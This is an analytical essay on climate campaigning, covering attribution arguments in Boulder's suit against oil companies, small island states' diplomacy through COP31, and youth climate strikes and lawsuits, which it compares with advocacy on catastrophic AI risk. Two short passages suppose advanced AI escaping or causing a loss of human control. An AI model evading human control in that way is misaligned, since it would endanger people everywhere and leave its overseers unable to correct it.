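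Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from the case, so the Court could split 4–4, which would let the suit continue in Colorado. The justices could also decide that they shouldn't have taken the case before a trial. They won't rule on whether the climate science is right or whether these companies harmed Boulder. If Boulder wins, it will still have to prove the harm.

### What the defendants' side argues

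Outside groups have still presented scientific arguments to the Court in briefs. The Breakthrough Institute, an American research centre that promotes technological solutions to environmental problems, filed one supporting the companies in May 2026. The environmental group NRDC supported the other side in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae Natural Resources Defense Council in Support of Respondents*.

The Breakthrough Institute's main argument, which also defeated Kivalina in 2009, is that greenhouse gases mix, so nobody can trace one company's emissions to one place. Nobody can trace the molecules, but because they mix, a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted, so a model can calculate a company's share of warming from its emissions alone. The institute adds that the shares are trivial, and puts the warming from 505 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at 0.0001–0.0003°C. The arithmetic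 is fair, and Ricke and Caldeira's median figure gives about 0.0003°C. However, the 505 million tonnes are an estimate of the extra emissions in one year from US government energy policies, whereas the large carbon majors have sold fuel for many decades. ExxonMobil, one of Quilcaille and colleagues' 14 largest, therefore accounts for hundredths of a degree.

The institute also argues that if the reasoning works against Suncor, it works against everyone who drives a pickup truck. The court in Hamm reasoned that one person's contribution is too small to create liability. It didn't have to say how large a contribution must be, because RWE's was plainly large enough. Quilcaille and colleagues' finding about Elgaugol makes that threshold harder to set, since by their ratio even a very small share of emissions looks decisive.

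A harder objection is that drivers, airlines and power stations burn the fuel, while oil companies only sell it. Quilcaille and colleagues assign all of a product's emissions to the company that extracted the fuel, which they call a modelling choice. Someone else could assign the same tonne to the power station or to the household that used the electricity, and if each took full responsibility, the shares would add up to far more than 100%. Scientific evidence can't settle which of them should pay. Boulder answers that the companies misled their customers, as tobacco companies did. The Breakthrough Institute replies that Boulder would then have to show how much extra fuel people burned because of the deception. That seems right for any claim that rests on deception alone. Source attribution doesn't help estimate that amount, because the model removes all of a company's emissions, not just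 those caused by deception.

The choice of baseline raises a similar problem. The model removes ExxonMobil's emissions without adding any from other producers, but motorists would probably have bought much of the same petrol from somebody else. A defendant would argue that its existence therefore made almost no difference. But every producer could argue the same, and then nobody would have caused the warming. Courts have met this argument in other fields and don't usually excuse a polluter because a competitor would have polluted instead. Climate modelling also can't settle whether to count emissions from before a company could have known about the danger, so courts have to decide that too.

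The Breakthrough Institute makes a stronger case about which events scientists study. It counts 3.6 times as many attribution studies of extreme heat as of extreme winter weather. Quilcaille and colleagues avoided picking individual cases by studying all 226 heatwaves in the database, but only nine of these were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, where many more occurred than the database records.

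The institute also cites Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2025), who applied a common attribution method to simulations without human emissions and still found an apparent human effect. Natural swings such as El Niño can warm the whole planet and one region in the same year, and the method can misclassify this as a trend. Quilcaille and colleagues used a method of this kind, but their error should be smaller because they also fitted it to simulations that run to 2100, in which warming is much larger than any natural swing.

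The two briefs disagree most directly about fire, which matters in Boulder County because the Marshall fire destroyed more than 1,000 homes there in December 2021. The Breakthrough Institute says that broad assessments have detected no climate signal in fire weather, relying on an essay by its own co-director. NRDC answers with the National Academies' 2026 report, but acknowledges that the report's confidence is higher for fire weather than for any specific wildfire. If Boulder gets its trial, it will find it easier to link emissions to its hotter summers than to the Marshall fire.

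### The reaction to the lawsuits

A campaign that names a defendant gains a wealthy opponent with a strong reason to attack the evidence. The Breakthrough Institute quotes one of Boulder's lawyers as saying that if plaintiffs begin to win, every defendant "immediately declares bankruptcy". Companies that hear this will fight the very first case as hard as they can.

The companies have powerful allies. The Trump administration urged the justices to end the Boulder suit (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). Weeks before the hearing, Republicans in Congress introduced bills to shield fossil fuel companies from climate lawsuits. More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the ruling (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). In 2024, Vermont and New York passed laws that charge large producers for past emissions,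 and the US Justice Department sued both states the following year. The fight also reached scientists when the president opened an investigation of the National Academies days after their report on attribution.

Some of the hostility would have come anyway, since opponents attacked climate science long before anyone used it in court. But the lawsuits gave them a new reason to attack attribution research. Quilcaille and colleagues write that their results help to fill "evidentiary gaps", and one of them is a legal scholar. Being open about this connection to litigation is better than hiding it, but it makes it easier for opponents to describe the whole field as advocacy.

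### Loss, danger and a traceable contributor

Kivalina and Boulder could point to losses they had already suffered. Lliuya couldn't, but his case is more useful to people worried about catastrophic AI risk, because the Hamm court was willing in principle to order prevention before the damage occurred. However, it required proof of a concrete danger and found a 1% chance over 30 years too low. AI researchers' median estimate of 5% for an existential catastrophe is higher, but it is a summary of opinions, and in Hamm even a general adjustment for climate change wasn't specific enough. A court might well demand less if the threatened harm were mass death rather than a few centimetres of water, but it would still need some way to establish the probability.

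A plaintiff would also be hard to find. American courts generally require an injury particular to the person who sues, and extinction would happen to everyone. Defendants would be much easier to identify than in climate cases, because only a few companies build the most advanced systems, and a court wouldn't have to divide responsibility among 180 producers and everyone who bought from them. Lawsuits over present AI harms can name both a victim and a company. They could make developers more careful in general, but a judge can award damages for a fraud or a death without deciding whether the same technology might one day escape human control.

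## Small island states as a moral voice in climate negotiations

Some frontline communities are whole countries, which gives them a formal voice that Kivalina had to seek in court. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 11,000 people, has a seat at the United Nations and a General Assembly vote equal to China's. Since 1990, small island states have used such seats to argue that other countries' emissions threaten their survival. They helped to put a 1.5°C limit into the Paris Agreement and obtained a favourable opinion from the UN's highest court. They have had much less success in getting emissions cut, and they gained very little at the climate summit of November 2026.

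### An alliance of the least powerful

In 1987, after waves had flooded the capital of the Maldives, President Maumoon Abdul Gayoom warned the General Assembly that rising seas could mean the death of his nation. Small states met in the Maldives two years later to discuss the danger, and in 1990 they founded the Alliance of Small Island States, in time to negotiate the first climate treaty as a bloc. The alliance now has 39 members. Its chair, Ilana Seid of Palau, said that each state has "little leverage" alone but together they can speak "pretty loudly" (Delgado and Fraser, 2026, *With heightened stakes, the world's small islands demand 'more action'*).

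Small island states' moral standing comes from how little they emit and how much they could lose. Together they produce less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gases. Atoll states are strips of coral sand and rubble only a few metres above the sea, so their people can't move inland from a flooded coast as people in a large country can. Few groups fit Keck and Sikkink's description of vulnerable victims so well. This standing belongs more to the group than to each member, since Trinidad and Tobago exports natural gas and Singapore refines oil.

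The alliance made early proposals on both compensation and emissions cuts, which influenced what other governments discussed more than what they agreed to. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed on the alliance's behalf that industrialised countries pay into an insurance pool, according to their income and emissions, to compensate low-lying islands for losses from sea-level rise. The 1992 treaty mentioned insurance only as something to consider, and governments didn't agree to set up a fund for such losses until 2022. In 1994 Trinidad and Tobago submitted the alliance's draft of a protocol under which industrialised countries would cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a target of about 5% and gave them until 2012 to meet it.

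### How 1.5°C got into the Paris Agreement

The European Union had favoured limiting warming to 2°C since 1996. Island states thought this much warming would kill their reefs and eventually flood their land, and in 2008 they began calling for a limit of 1.5°C. At the Copenhagen summit in December 2009, campaigners took up the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Tuvalu proposed a new binding protocol that would also have placed obligations on large developing countries. China, India and Saudi Arabia objected, and Tuvalu held up the talks in protest. The dispute exposed a split among developing countries that had usually negotiated together.

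A small group of leaders wrote the final text, the Copenhagen Accord. Mark Lynas, a British writer who was advising the Maldives, described in the *Guardian* how China's delegate tried to remove the 1.5°C figure. President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives asked, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" The accord mentioned 1.5°C only in a promise to consider a stricter goal by 2015. Tuvalu rejected the accord anyway, and because decisions required consensus, the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it.

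That weak promise was useful because it led to a formal review in which scientists and negotiators compared the two limits. The review concluded in 2015 that 2°C was not a safe level of warming. Saudi Arabia, which had earlier blocked a request for a technical paper on 1.5°C, resisted giving the conclusion any weight. But the islands had gained allies in Africa and among the poorest countries, and by the Paris summit that December more than 100 governments supported the lower limit.

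Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought many small island states together with richer countries. As a child, he had seen the flash of an American hydrogen bomb test. He held quiet meetings with European and other ministers for months, and the group called itself the High Ambition Coalition. The European Union was in it from the start, the United States joined during the Paris summit, and Brazil followed. The Paris Agreement committed governments to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

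In return, the islands accepted a limit on the separate article they won on "loss and damage", the harm that people can't adapt to. The United States insisted on a sentence in the accompanying decision stating that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Several island states declared when they joined the agreement that they were not renouncing any rights under other international law.

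### Moral argument or bargaining?

Scholars give moral argument some of the credit for the islands' influence. Carola Betzold (2010), who studied the first years of the Alliance of Small Island States, described it as "borrowing" power it didn't have, partly by appealing to moral principles and partly by relying on outside experts. Inés de Águeda Corneloup and Arthur Mol (2014) also stressed moral leadership in their study of the islands at the Copenhagen talks. Radoslav Dimitrov (2016), a political scientist who took part in the Paris talks, agreed that persuasion changed governments' positions there, but thought the arguments that worked were about the economic benefits of climate action.

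Bargaining explains much of the rest. The European Union wanted regular reviews of every country's pledges and needed developing countries' support to get them. Accepting the 1.5°C limit also demanded little of governments at the time, since the agreement let each set its own emissions target. Liability would have been expensive for rich countries. The island states made the same moral claim for both in the same negotiation and won only the limit. Moral argument probably put 1.5°C on the agenda and made it embarrassing to oppose, but it couldn't make rich countries accept liability.

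Few governments foresaw the consequences of the 1.5°C limit. The Paris summit invited the IPCC to report on it, and in 2018 the IPCC concluded that meeting the limit would require reaching net zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050. That date soon appeared in national laws and company plans.

### A cabinet meeting under water

Seven weeks before Copenhagen, Nasheed and his ministers put on diving gear and held a cabinet meeting at a table on the floor of a lagoon. They communicated by hand signals and used waterproof pencils to sign an appeal for emissions cuts. In 2021 Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, recorded a speech for that year's summit, wearing a suit and tie and standing at a lectern. The camera then drew back to show him knee-deep in the sea.

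Both images were meant to show that a country could lose its government as well as its beaches. They didn't prove that the sea had risen, since anyone can dive into a lagoon or stand in the shallows. But they were obviously staged, so they avoided the mistake in the caption to SeaLegacy's starving bear. An obviously staged picture can show a future harm without making a false claim about the present. Journalists covered both stunts because real ministers performed them, and actors would probably have attracted much less attention.

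### From a classroom in Vanuatu to The Hague

The islands went to court and recovered part of what they had given up in Paris. Northeastern University's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) traces the case to a classroom at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu in 2019. A group of law students there wanted the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, to say what governments owe one another on climate change. Palau had sought such an opinion some years earlier but gave up when the United States opposed it.

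The General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion by an ordinary vote, so no single country could block the request. The students persuaded Vanuatu's government, which spent more than a year recruiting other governments. According to *UN members prepare for pivotal vote on landmark ICJ climate justice ruling* (2026), an article from the Pacific news service PINA, 132 states made the request together in 2023 and none opposed it.

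The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. According to IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change*, states have a duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions and may be legally responsible if they fail. The duty comes from general international law as well as the climate treaties, so a country can't escape it by leaving the Paris Agreement. Producing, licensing or subsidising fossil fuels can count as a breach. The court also treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal, because governments had endorsed it in later decisions. It added that a state which loses its land doesn't necessarily stop being a state.

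A country that breaks these rules may owe compensation, but only if the injured state can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage. The judges accepted that this link is harder to prove for climate damage than for local pollution, but not impossible. Attribution studies may help, but an island state would still face much the same problem of proof as Lliuya did against RWE.

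The opinion isn't binding, so Vanuatu went back to the General Assembly for a resolution endorsing it. It softened the text to win votes. PINA reports that a call for a "rapid, just and quantified phase‑out" of fossil fuels became an appeal to transition away from them. The United States pressed Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution, according to the Italian weekly Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026). The Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against.

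China voted in favour, and the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* counts 63 co-sponsors. Vanuatu had hoped to match the 132 that co-sponsored the 2023 request for the opinion. Governments were evidently more willing to ask what the law was than to co-sponsor a resolution supporting the answer. Like the opinion, the resolution isn't binding, but national courts can use the opinion in binding judgments. Internazionale notes that a Dutch court cited the opinion when it ruled that the Netherlands was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island under Dutch rule.

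### Antalya, November 2026

Six months after that vote, the islands took their demands to COP31, the annual UN climate summit, in Antalya, Turkey. Australia led the negotiations, and Pacific leaders expected this to help them. Delgado and Fraser report that the alliance wanted governments to keep the 1.5°C goal alive and provide $500 million for climate resilience and $200 million for early-warning systems. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, called 1.5°C "our survival line", according to PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026). He asked for a final decision that welcomed the court's opinion, sped up the move away from fossil fuels and tripled the money for adaptation by 2035.

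A COP31 draft of 19 November met some of the Pacific's demands. Tikotikovatu-Sefeti (2026), in *COP31 draft recognises Pacific climate demands, but leaves questions over delivery*, reports that it credited the Pacific with obtaining the court's opinion and supported efforts to triple adaptation money, but did not commit anyone to phase out fossil fuels. The draft also showed that countries had requested about $2.8 billion under one loss and damage programme, which had about $342 million available.

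Even that draft was not adopted. *COP flop triggers backlash in Australia; Pacific nations express despair* (Menon and Jackson, 2026) reports that the summit ended on 22 November without an overall agreement, the first to do so since Copenhagen. Pressure from Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had kept the role of fossil fuels out of the proposed text. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations then rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). In Reuters' *Countries react as COP31 climate talks collapse* (2026), the Australian minister who led the negotiations said some countries had insisted on mentioning the move away from fossil fuels, while others had threatened to veto any text that did.

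Governments adopted some smaller decisions, including a limited one on support for countries hit by disasters. But the islands got no agreement on finance, and PINA's *No deal* (2026) reports that oil producers made none of the extra pledges the islands had requested for a Pacific resilience fund.

The alliance may not have been united either. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that some island states backed the EU's demand for a plan to move away from fossil fuels, while others opposed putting it in the decision. The publisher, Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries and blames the EU for the collapse, so this account needs confirmation. The split is plausible, though, because an island government that needs money for sea walls this year has a reason to accept a weak text, while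 one that thinks only lower emissions can save its country has a reason to refuse.

The two votes at the United Nations and the failure in Antalya differ mainly in their rules. The General Assembly needs only a majority, so eight opponents could do no more than register their objection. At the climate summits, a few countries can block what all the others want. In PINA's *Vanuatu calls for UN climate summit reform, warns of backsliding* (2026), Regenvanu blames the Arab bloc, Russia and a group of developing countries that includes Saudi Arabia and India, and calls for reform of the process. Some countries want majority voting. The islands would then lose their power to block a text, which Tuvalu used in Copenhagen, but judging by the May vote count, they would probably gain more than they lost. Oil producers have strong reason to block that change too.

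### Doomed islands and growing ones

Some critics object to the sinking-island story itself. Carol Farbotko, an Australian geographer, argued in *Wishful Sinking* (2010) that environmentalists had turned Tuvalu into a laboratory where the rest of the world could watch its own future. This made the islands proof of a global crisis, and the proof would be complete only when they disappeared. In this story, islanders are future refugees with no say in what happens to them. The story may also deter people from investing in countries they expect to disappear.

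Many islanders agree with much of this criticism. In 2014 activists who called themselves the Pacific Climate Warriors paddled canoes into the path of coal ships at Newcastle, Australia, under the slogan "We are not drowning. We are fighting." Atiterentaai Rinimarawa, a 24-year-old representative of Kiribati, told Delgado and Fraser in Antalya, "We are not asking for sympathy". But island governments have themselves used the story of national extinction, and Kofe's speech from the sea depended on it. Leaving is also a real choice for many people. When Australia offered 280 visas a year to Tuvaluans in 2025, applicants and their family members made up most of the population. The visas let people work, study and come back, so the applications don't show that Tuvaluans have given up on their country.

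Other critics point out that many atolls are not shrinking. Paul Kench, Murray Ford and Susan Owen (2018) compared aerial photographs and satellite images of Tuvalu's 101 islands from 1971 to 2014. Nearly three-quarters of the islands had grown, and total land area had increased by 2.9%, although the sea there had risen about twice as fast as the global average. Waves break up coral and wash sand and rubble ashore, which can build an island up or shift it along the reef. But researchers in the Solomon Islands have recorded five islands that disappeared, all small and uninhabited.

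Enele Sopoaga, then Tuvalu's prime minister, replied, correctly, that new land isn't necessarily land where people can live. A bank of fresh rubble has no soil or drinking water, and an island can gain area while salt water ruins its wells and gardens. Curt Storlazzi and colleagues (2018) estimated that many atolls could become uninhabitable by the middle of this century, because waves would flood them too often for the groundwater to recover. Past growth is also a poor guide to the future once the sea rises faster and warmer water kills the coral that supplies the sand. Still, when campaigners say that Tuvalu is sinking, opponents can easily embarrass them with a map showing that its land area has grown, so the claim that it is becoming uninhabitable is much safer, though less vivid.

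The most serious objection is that thirty-six years of moral argument have not cut emissions enough. The UN now expects warming to pass 1.5°C. Adelle Thomas, a climate scientist from the Bahamas, told Delgado and Fraser that the talks have still prevented higher temperatures. Projections from the UN Environment Programme give this some support. In 2025 the programme expected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for some of that fall, and nobody has worked out how much the islands contributed.

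Island governments have responded to the COP31 talks in Antalya by looking for smaller groups that can act without the objectors. Tuvalu's climate minister, Maina Talia, said in PINA's *Pacific goes it alone as Bowen’s COP31 talks collapse* (2026) that the country would advance "with those willing to show up". In 2027 Tuvalu and Ireland will host a conference on moving away from fossil fuels. The countries that produce most of those fuels may stay away, in which case they couldn't veto an agreement but wouldn't be bound by it either.

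### Sovereign, exposed and nearly blameless

Other groups would find this technique hard to copy. The islands needed to be sovereign, because only states can block a summit text or vote in the General Assembly. They needed to face the danger earlier and more severely than the countries they were addressing, or they would have had no special claim to be heard. They also needed to have done almost nothing to cause it. Bonaire meets the last two conditions, but it is part of the Netherlands, so its people had to go to a Dutch court.

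No country is in this position on catastrophic AI risk. Most countries have no company developing frontier AI, so their governments could fairly complain that a few others are endangering their citizens without consent. But a loss of human control would threaten Americans and Chinese as much as Tuvaluans, and a small state couldn't claim that it would be harmed first. That weakens the moral argument, though it strengthens an appeal to self-interest, which the islands could rarely make to a coal exporter. People whom AI has already harmed, such as the families of those whose deaths are linked to chatbots, have a distinct moral claim, but unlike the islands they have no seat at the United Nations.

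## Youth climate strikes and the claims of future generations

Most children can't vote, unlike small island states, which have votes at the United Nations. Yet children will live with climate change for longer than the adults who decide on emissions. In 2018 and 2019 pupils began to skip school in protest, and millions of people joined them. The protests seem to have won some votes for Germany's Green party, but the marches have since shrunk. Young people have also sued governments, and American courts have asked them for evidence of harm they have already suffered.

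### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

Many of the people today's emissions will harm do not exist yet, so they can't vote, march or sue. Living children are the closest substitute. Someone born in 2010 will turn 70 in 2080, so a teenager who protests about late-century heat is both a future victim and a stand-in for people born later. Atlas Sarrafoğlu, a young organiser from Turkey quoted in *6.6 million people demand action after week of climate strikes*, feared that "my dreams of having a happy future will be taken away from me".

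Children have a strong claim as victims because they did almost nothing to cause climate change and will see more of it than their grandparents. Wim Thiery and colleagues (2021) estimated that under the climate pledges of the time, a child born in 2020 would live through about seven times as many heatwaves as someone born in 1960. Living children also avoid a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit raised about the unborn. A big change in energy policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so most people alive in 2150 would never have existed under a different policy and can hardly complain that the policy made them worse off. Parfit thought such a policy could still be wrong, but a 15-year-old can make the simpler complaint that it will harm someone who already exists.

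Children have a weaker claim to represent the unborn. Seas will keep rising for centuries after today's children have died, and a plan that delayed the worst effects until 2150 would serve them better than it would serve their great-grandchildren. Teenagers in rich countries will also inherit wealth that burning fossil fuels helped to create, and most will become emitters themselves.

Nobody elected the strikers, and many people their age disagree with them. First-time voters in Germany's 2021 election gave the Greens and the pro-market FDP 23% each, according to The Spectator Australia (2021). At the 2024 European election, the Greens' share among Germans under 25 fell to 11%, from 34% in 2019, and the far-right AfD overtook them. Some of those who left wanted more climate action. DW's *Why are young German voters abandoning the Greens?* quotes a 19-year-old activist who felt that the governing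 coalition, which included the Greens, had left her generation behind. She took hope from young people's votes for tiny parties that also backed climate protection.

### From one pupil to several million marchers

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a 15-year-old from Stockholm, began sitting outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. She did this every school day until the general election three weeks later, then every Friday. The movement that copied her became known as Fridays for Future.

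Strikes normally work by costing an employer money. Pupils who miss lessons cost the government nothing, so the school strike worked by breaking a rule in public, which forced teachers and ministers to respond. It also raised the awkward question of why children should study for a future that adults were neglecting. The strike recurred every week, and a whole class could join. According to Fortune (2019), the strikers drew on the American civil rights struggle, among other movements. In 1963 schoolchildren had marched in Birmingham, Alabama, partly because their parents could lose their jobs for marching.

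The strikes spread across Europe in late 2018. On 15 March 2019, the date of the first global strike, about 300,000 people marched in Germany. Organisers timed the week of strikes on 20–27 September to coincide with a UN climate summit in New York, and they called on adults to join.

The usual attendance figure for that week, 7.6 million, comes from the organisers. The campaign group 350.org first announced six million in *Over six million people demand action after week of climate strikes* (2019), then 6.6 million, and raised the total again as more reports came in. *7 million people demand action after week of climate strikes* (2019) lists more than 6,100 events in 185 countries. De Moor, Uba and colleagues repeat the 7.6 million in *Protest for a future II*, but their own estimates for the 19 cities they studied show how rough such counts are. They put the Berlin march at between 100,000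 and 270,000 people. It is safe to say that several million people took part, but the counts are too rough to support a figure as precise as 7.6 million.

By then the school strike no longer drew mainly schoolchildren. De Moor and colleagues approached over 13,000 systematically chosen demonstrators and received 3,154 responses. Across the countries surveyed, the average share of respondents aged 14 to 19 fell from 45% in March to 31% in September, and the median age rose from 21 to 28. The survey left out most children under 15, so the actual crowds were somewhat younger than the respondents. The demonstrators were also well educated, and a large share of the young ones had a parent who had been to university.

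The pandemic then stopped the marches. University of Vienna's *Scientists for Future become more active* describes the largest global strike since the pandemic began, with 1,068 actions in 68 countries, about a sixth of the number of actions in September 2019. RIFS (2022), a research institute in Potsdam, reports that activists from poorer countries took over the movement's global communication channels in 2021 and emphasized justice more. Thunberg held her last school strike in 2023, when she left school. By early 2024 some German groups had dissolved, and almost two-thirds of Germans in one poll said the movement had failed, according to DW's *Fridays for Future in Germany has a new strategy* (2024).

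In 2026 the movement is much smaller but still active. Organisers counted about 10,000 people in Vienna on 16 October, compared with the 30,000 researchers estimated there in September 2019. On 13 November 3,000 people marched in Hamburg, fewer than in earlier years (Böhm, *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen*, 2026), and only hundreds took part across the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rhein-Zeitung, *Hunderte Teilnehmende bei «Klimastreiks» in Rheinland-Pfalz*, 2026). The strikes also compete with a newer youth movement, "Gen Z regelt" (roughly, "Gen Z will sort it out"), which called its own demonstration in Stuttgart for the following day (Stuttgarter Nachrichten, *Fridays for Future in Stuttgart*).

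The organisers' message has changed too. In 2019 the movement asked people to care about its members' future, but by 2026 it could point to harm that people of every age had felt that summer. The German call to strike, Fridays for Future's *Klimastreik 13.11.2026* (2026), begins with the summer's heat, which it blames for 16,000 deaths in Germany. News.at's *Fridays For Future-Klimastreik nach Rekordhitze* (2026) reports that organisers in Vienna spoke of flats too hot to sleep in and workers collapsing on building sites.

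### Did the strikes change votes?

The best evidence on voting comes from Germany. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, collected the dates and places of 3,906 climate protests in 2019. They worked out where the marchers lived by using mobile phone data to find unusually heavy travel from each county to the protests. They then compared this travel with the change in the Greens' vote in 960 county results from European, federal and state elections.

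The Greens gained 0.76 percentage points more in counties where participation was one standard deviation higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.99. Their average share in the previous elections was 15.4%, so this is a relative gain of about 5% (the paper misprints it as 0.5%). Turnout did not rise detectably, so the gain came from people who switched parties. Switching votes counts as costly action on the ladder of outcomes, and few of the message experiments measured costly action.

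Counties that were already turning green might have produced both more marchers and more Green voters. Fabel and colleagues used the weather to test for this. Rain on 15 March 2019 kept some people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, and fewer of them marched later. The researchers estimated a gain of 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.85, using only the differences in participation that rain explained and allowing for the similarity of neighbouring counties. A more standard version of the calculation gave 2.3 points, but its interval, −0.15 to 4.8, included zero. The marches probably helped the Greens, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

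Parents accounted for much of the pattern. In a telephone poll with 76,563 responses, higher local participation was associated with a 0.46-point rise in the share of parents who intended to switch to the Greens. The researchers found no significant change among people without children at home. That fits the idea that children persuaded their parents, although the researchers couldn't tell whether a respondent's own child had marched. The shift among parents looks too small to explain the main result. If parents make up a quarter of voters and nobody else switched, it adds only about a tenth of a point to the Greens' total. The comparison is rough because the poll measured intentions and the main result measured votes, but either other adults switched as well or the county figure includes something besides the strikes.

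Comparing counties also can't show how the movement affected Germany as a whole. The share of Germans who named the environment as a pressing problem rose from about 10% to almost 60% during 2019. The strikes probably contributed, but two unusually hot summers may have as well. The rise didn't last, and by early 2024 climate ranked far behind war, inflation and immigration.

The evidence on Thunberg's personal influence is weaker. Anandita Sabherwal and colleagues (2021) analysed a representative survey of 1,303 American adults and found that those more familiar with Thunberg believed more strongly that they could reduce global warming by acting together, and had stronger intentions to act. This held across age groups and political views, though perhaps more strongly among liberals. But it was a single survey, and people who already want to act are more likely to have read about her. In the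 Swedish cities that de Moor and colleagues studied, more than half of marchers said that Thunberg had influenced their decision to come. She mattered less to adults elsewhere, many of whom had worried about the climate for years before they heard of her.

### Why judges asked for present injury

To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff must have standing. As in Kivalina's lawsuit, this requires a particular injury, past or imminent, that can be traced to the defendant. The court must also have the power to order a remedy. These requirements stop people from asking judges to overturn policies just because they dislike them, but they also make it very hard to sue on behalf of people who don't exist yet.

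*Juliana v. United States* presented both kinds of claim. In 2015, 21 young people sued the federal government for promoting fossil fuels, and the climate scientist James Hansen joined them as guardian for future generations. In 2020, an appeals court relied on harm that particular plaintiffs had already suffered. One had left home because water was scarce, and another had repeatedly fled floods. The judges accepted these injuries and found enough evidence of their cause to justify a trial. But two of the three decided that no court could design and supervise a national plan to cut emissions, so they ordered the case dismissed. It ended in 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

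Sixteen young people in Montana won with a narrower demand. The state's constitution promises a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations", but a state law barred officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed new projects. At the trial of *Held v. Montana* in 2023, the plaintiffs described wildfire smoke that made it hard to breathe and drought on a family ranch. The judge struck the law down, and the state's supreme court upheld the ruling in December 2024. A judge can strike down a law without supervising energy policy. The remedy was also modest, since officials had to consider emissions again but didn't have to reject any coal mines.

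Germany's Constitutional Court treated a future loss of freedom as a present one. Young people, including the strike leader Luisa Neubauer, challenged a 2019 law that set emissions targets only up to 2030. The judges used an estimate that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 and still do its share under the Paris Agreement. The law would leave less than one billion tonnes of that for after 2030. Governments would then have to impose drastic cuts, which would restrict almost everything people do, from travelling to heating a home. In March 2021 the court ruled that the law unfairly limited the complainants' later freedom and already violated their rights, because nobody could restore the emissions budget once it was used.

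Parliament raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65% and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* lists the ruling among the movement's effects. The strikes may have encouraged the complaint, but the judges' reasoning depended on a carbon budget. The judges also declined to treat people not yet born as having rights, so the young complainants won because their own futures were at stake.

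The latest federal youth lawsuit, *Lighthiser v. Trump*, failed. Twenty-two young people challenged three of President Trump's orders that promote fossil fuels. The trial judge found that climate change was a health emergency for children and that the orders contributed to the plaintiffs' injuries (Public Justice's *Lighthiser v. Trump*), but dismissed the case for lack of standing. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 2 June 2026, saying that the plaintiffs could "only speculate" that the orders caused the many agency decisions they complained of (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Defeats Youth in Climate Change Suit on Energy Policy* (2026)) and that supervising energy policy was not a job for judges (Inside Climate News' *Appeals Court Affirms Dismissal of Youth Climate Case Against Trump*). The plaintiffs' lawyers at Our Children's Trust point out in *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses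 the Case* (2026) that the appeals court never decided whether the young people were injured, but present injury alone is not enough for standing.

Two months earlier, the same court had rejected an argument that came much closer to the claims of future generations. When the US Environmental Protection Agency weighs up a regulation, it discounts future benefits, which means that it counts them for less the later they arrive. At 3% a year, preventing $100 of damage in 50 years' time is worth

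$100 ÷ 1.03⁵⁰ ≈ $23

today. The young plaintiffs argued that this discriminates against children, who will be alive when the damage comes. Bloomberg Law's *Youth Lose Appeal Over EPA’s Emissions ‘Discounting’ Rule* (2026) reports that they lost on injury, cause and remedy alike. In a passage of the ruling that Adler quotes in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the judges noted that the alleged discrimination did not even count as an injury that a court could recognise.

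### Objections to putting children in front

Some opponents accused adults of hiding behind children. One Australian critic quoted by the World Economic Forum (2019) complained of "professional adult activists using and abusing kids". The accusation had some basis, since a Swedish environmentalist, Bo Thorén, suggested a school strike to several young people before Thunberg began hers, and a climate start-up later used her name to attract investors without telling her. But most marchers were not following adults' orders. De Moor and colleagues found that 67% of the young people who were invited to the September 2019 marches were invited by a friend. Another worry is that adults who criticise a child look like bullies, which can protect weak arguments. Thunberg's best answer was to tell politicians to listen to scientists instead of to her.

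Others worried that the movement frightened young people. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. About 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. The survey can't show whether activists caused that distress or helped people cope with it. In the September marches, over 80% of respondents in Berlin and Vienna felt anxious, compared with around 45% in Stockholm and Prague. Yet 61% of young marchers said they had not lost hope. People without hope probably stayed at home, so this doesn't prove that marching helps. Young activists can at least encourage others, according to some participants in *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*.

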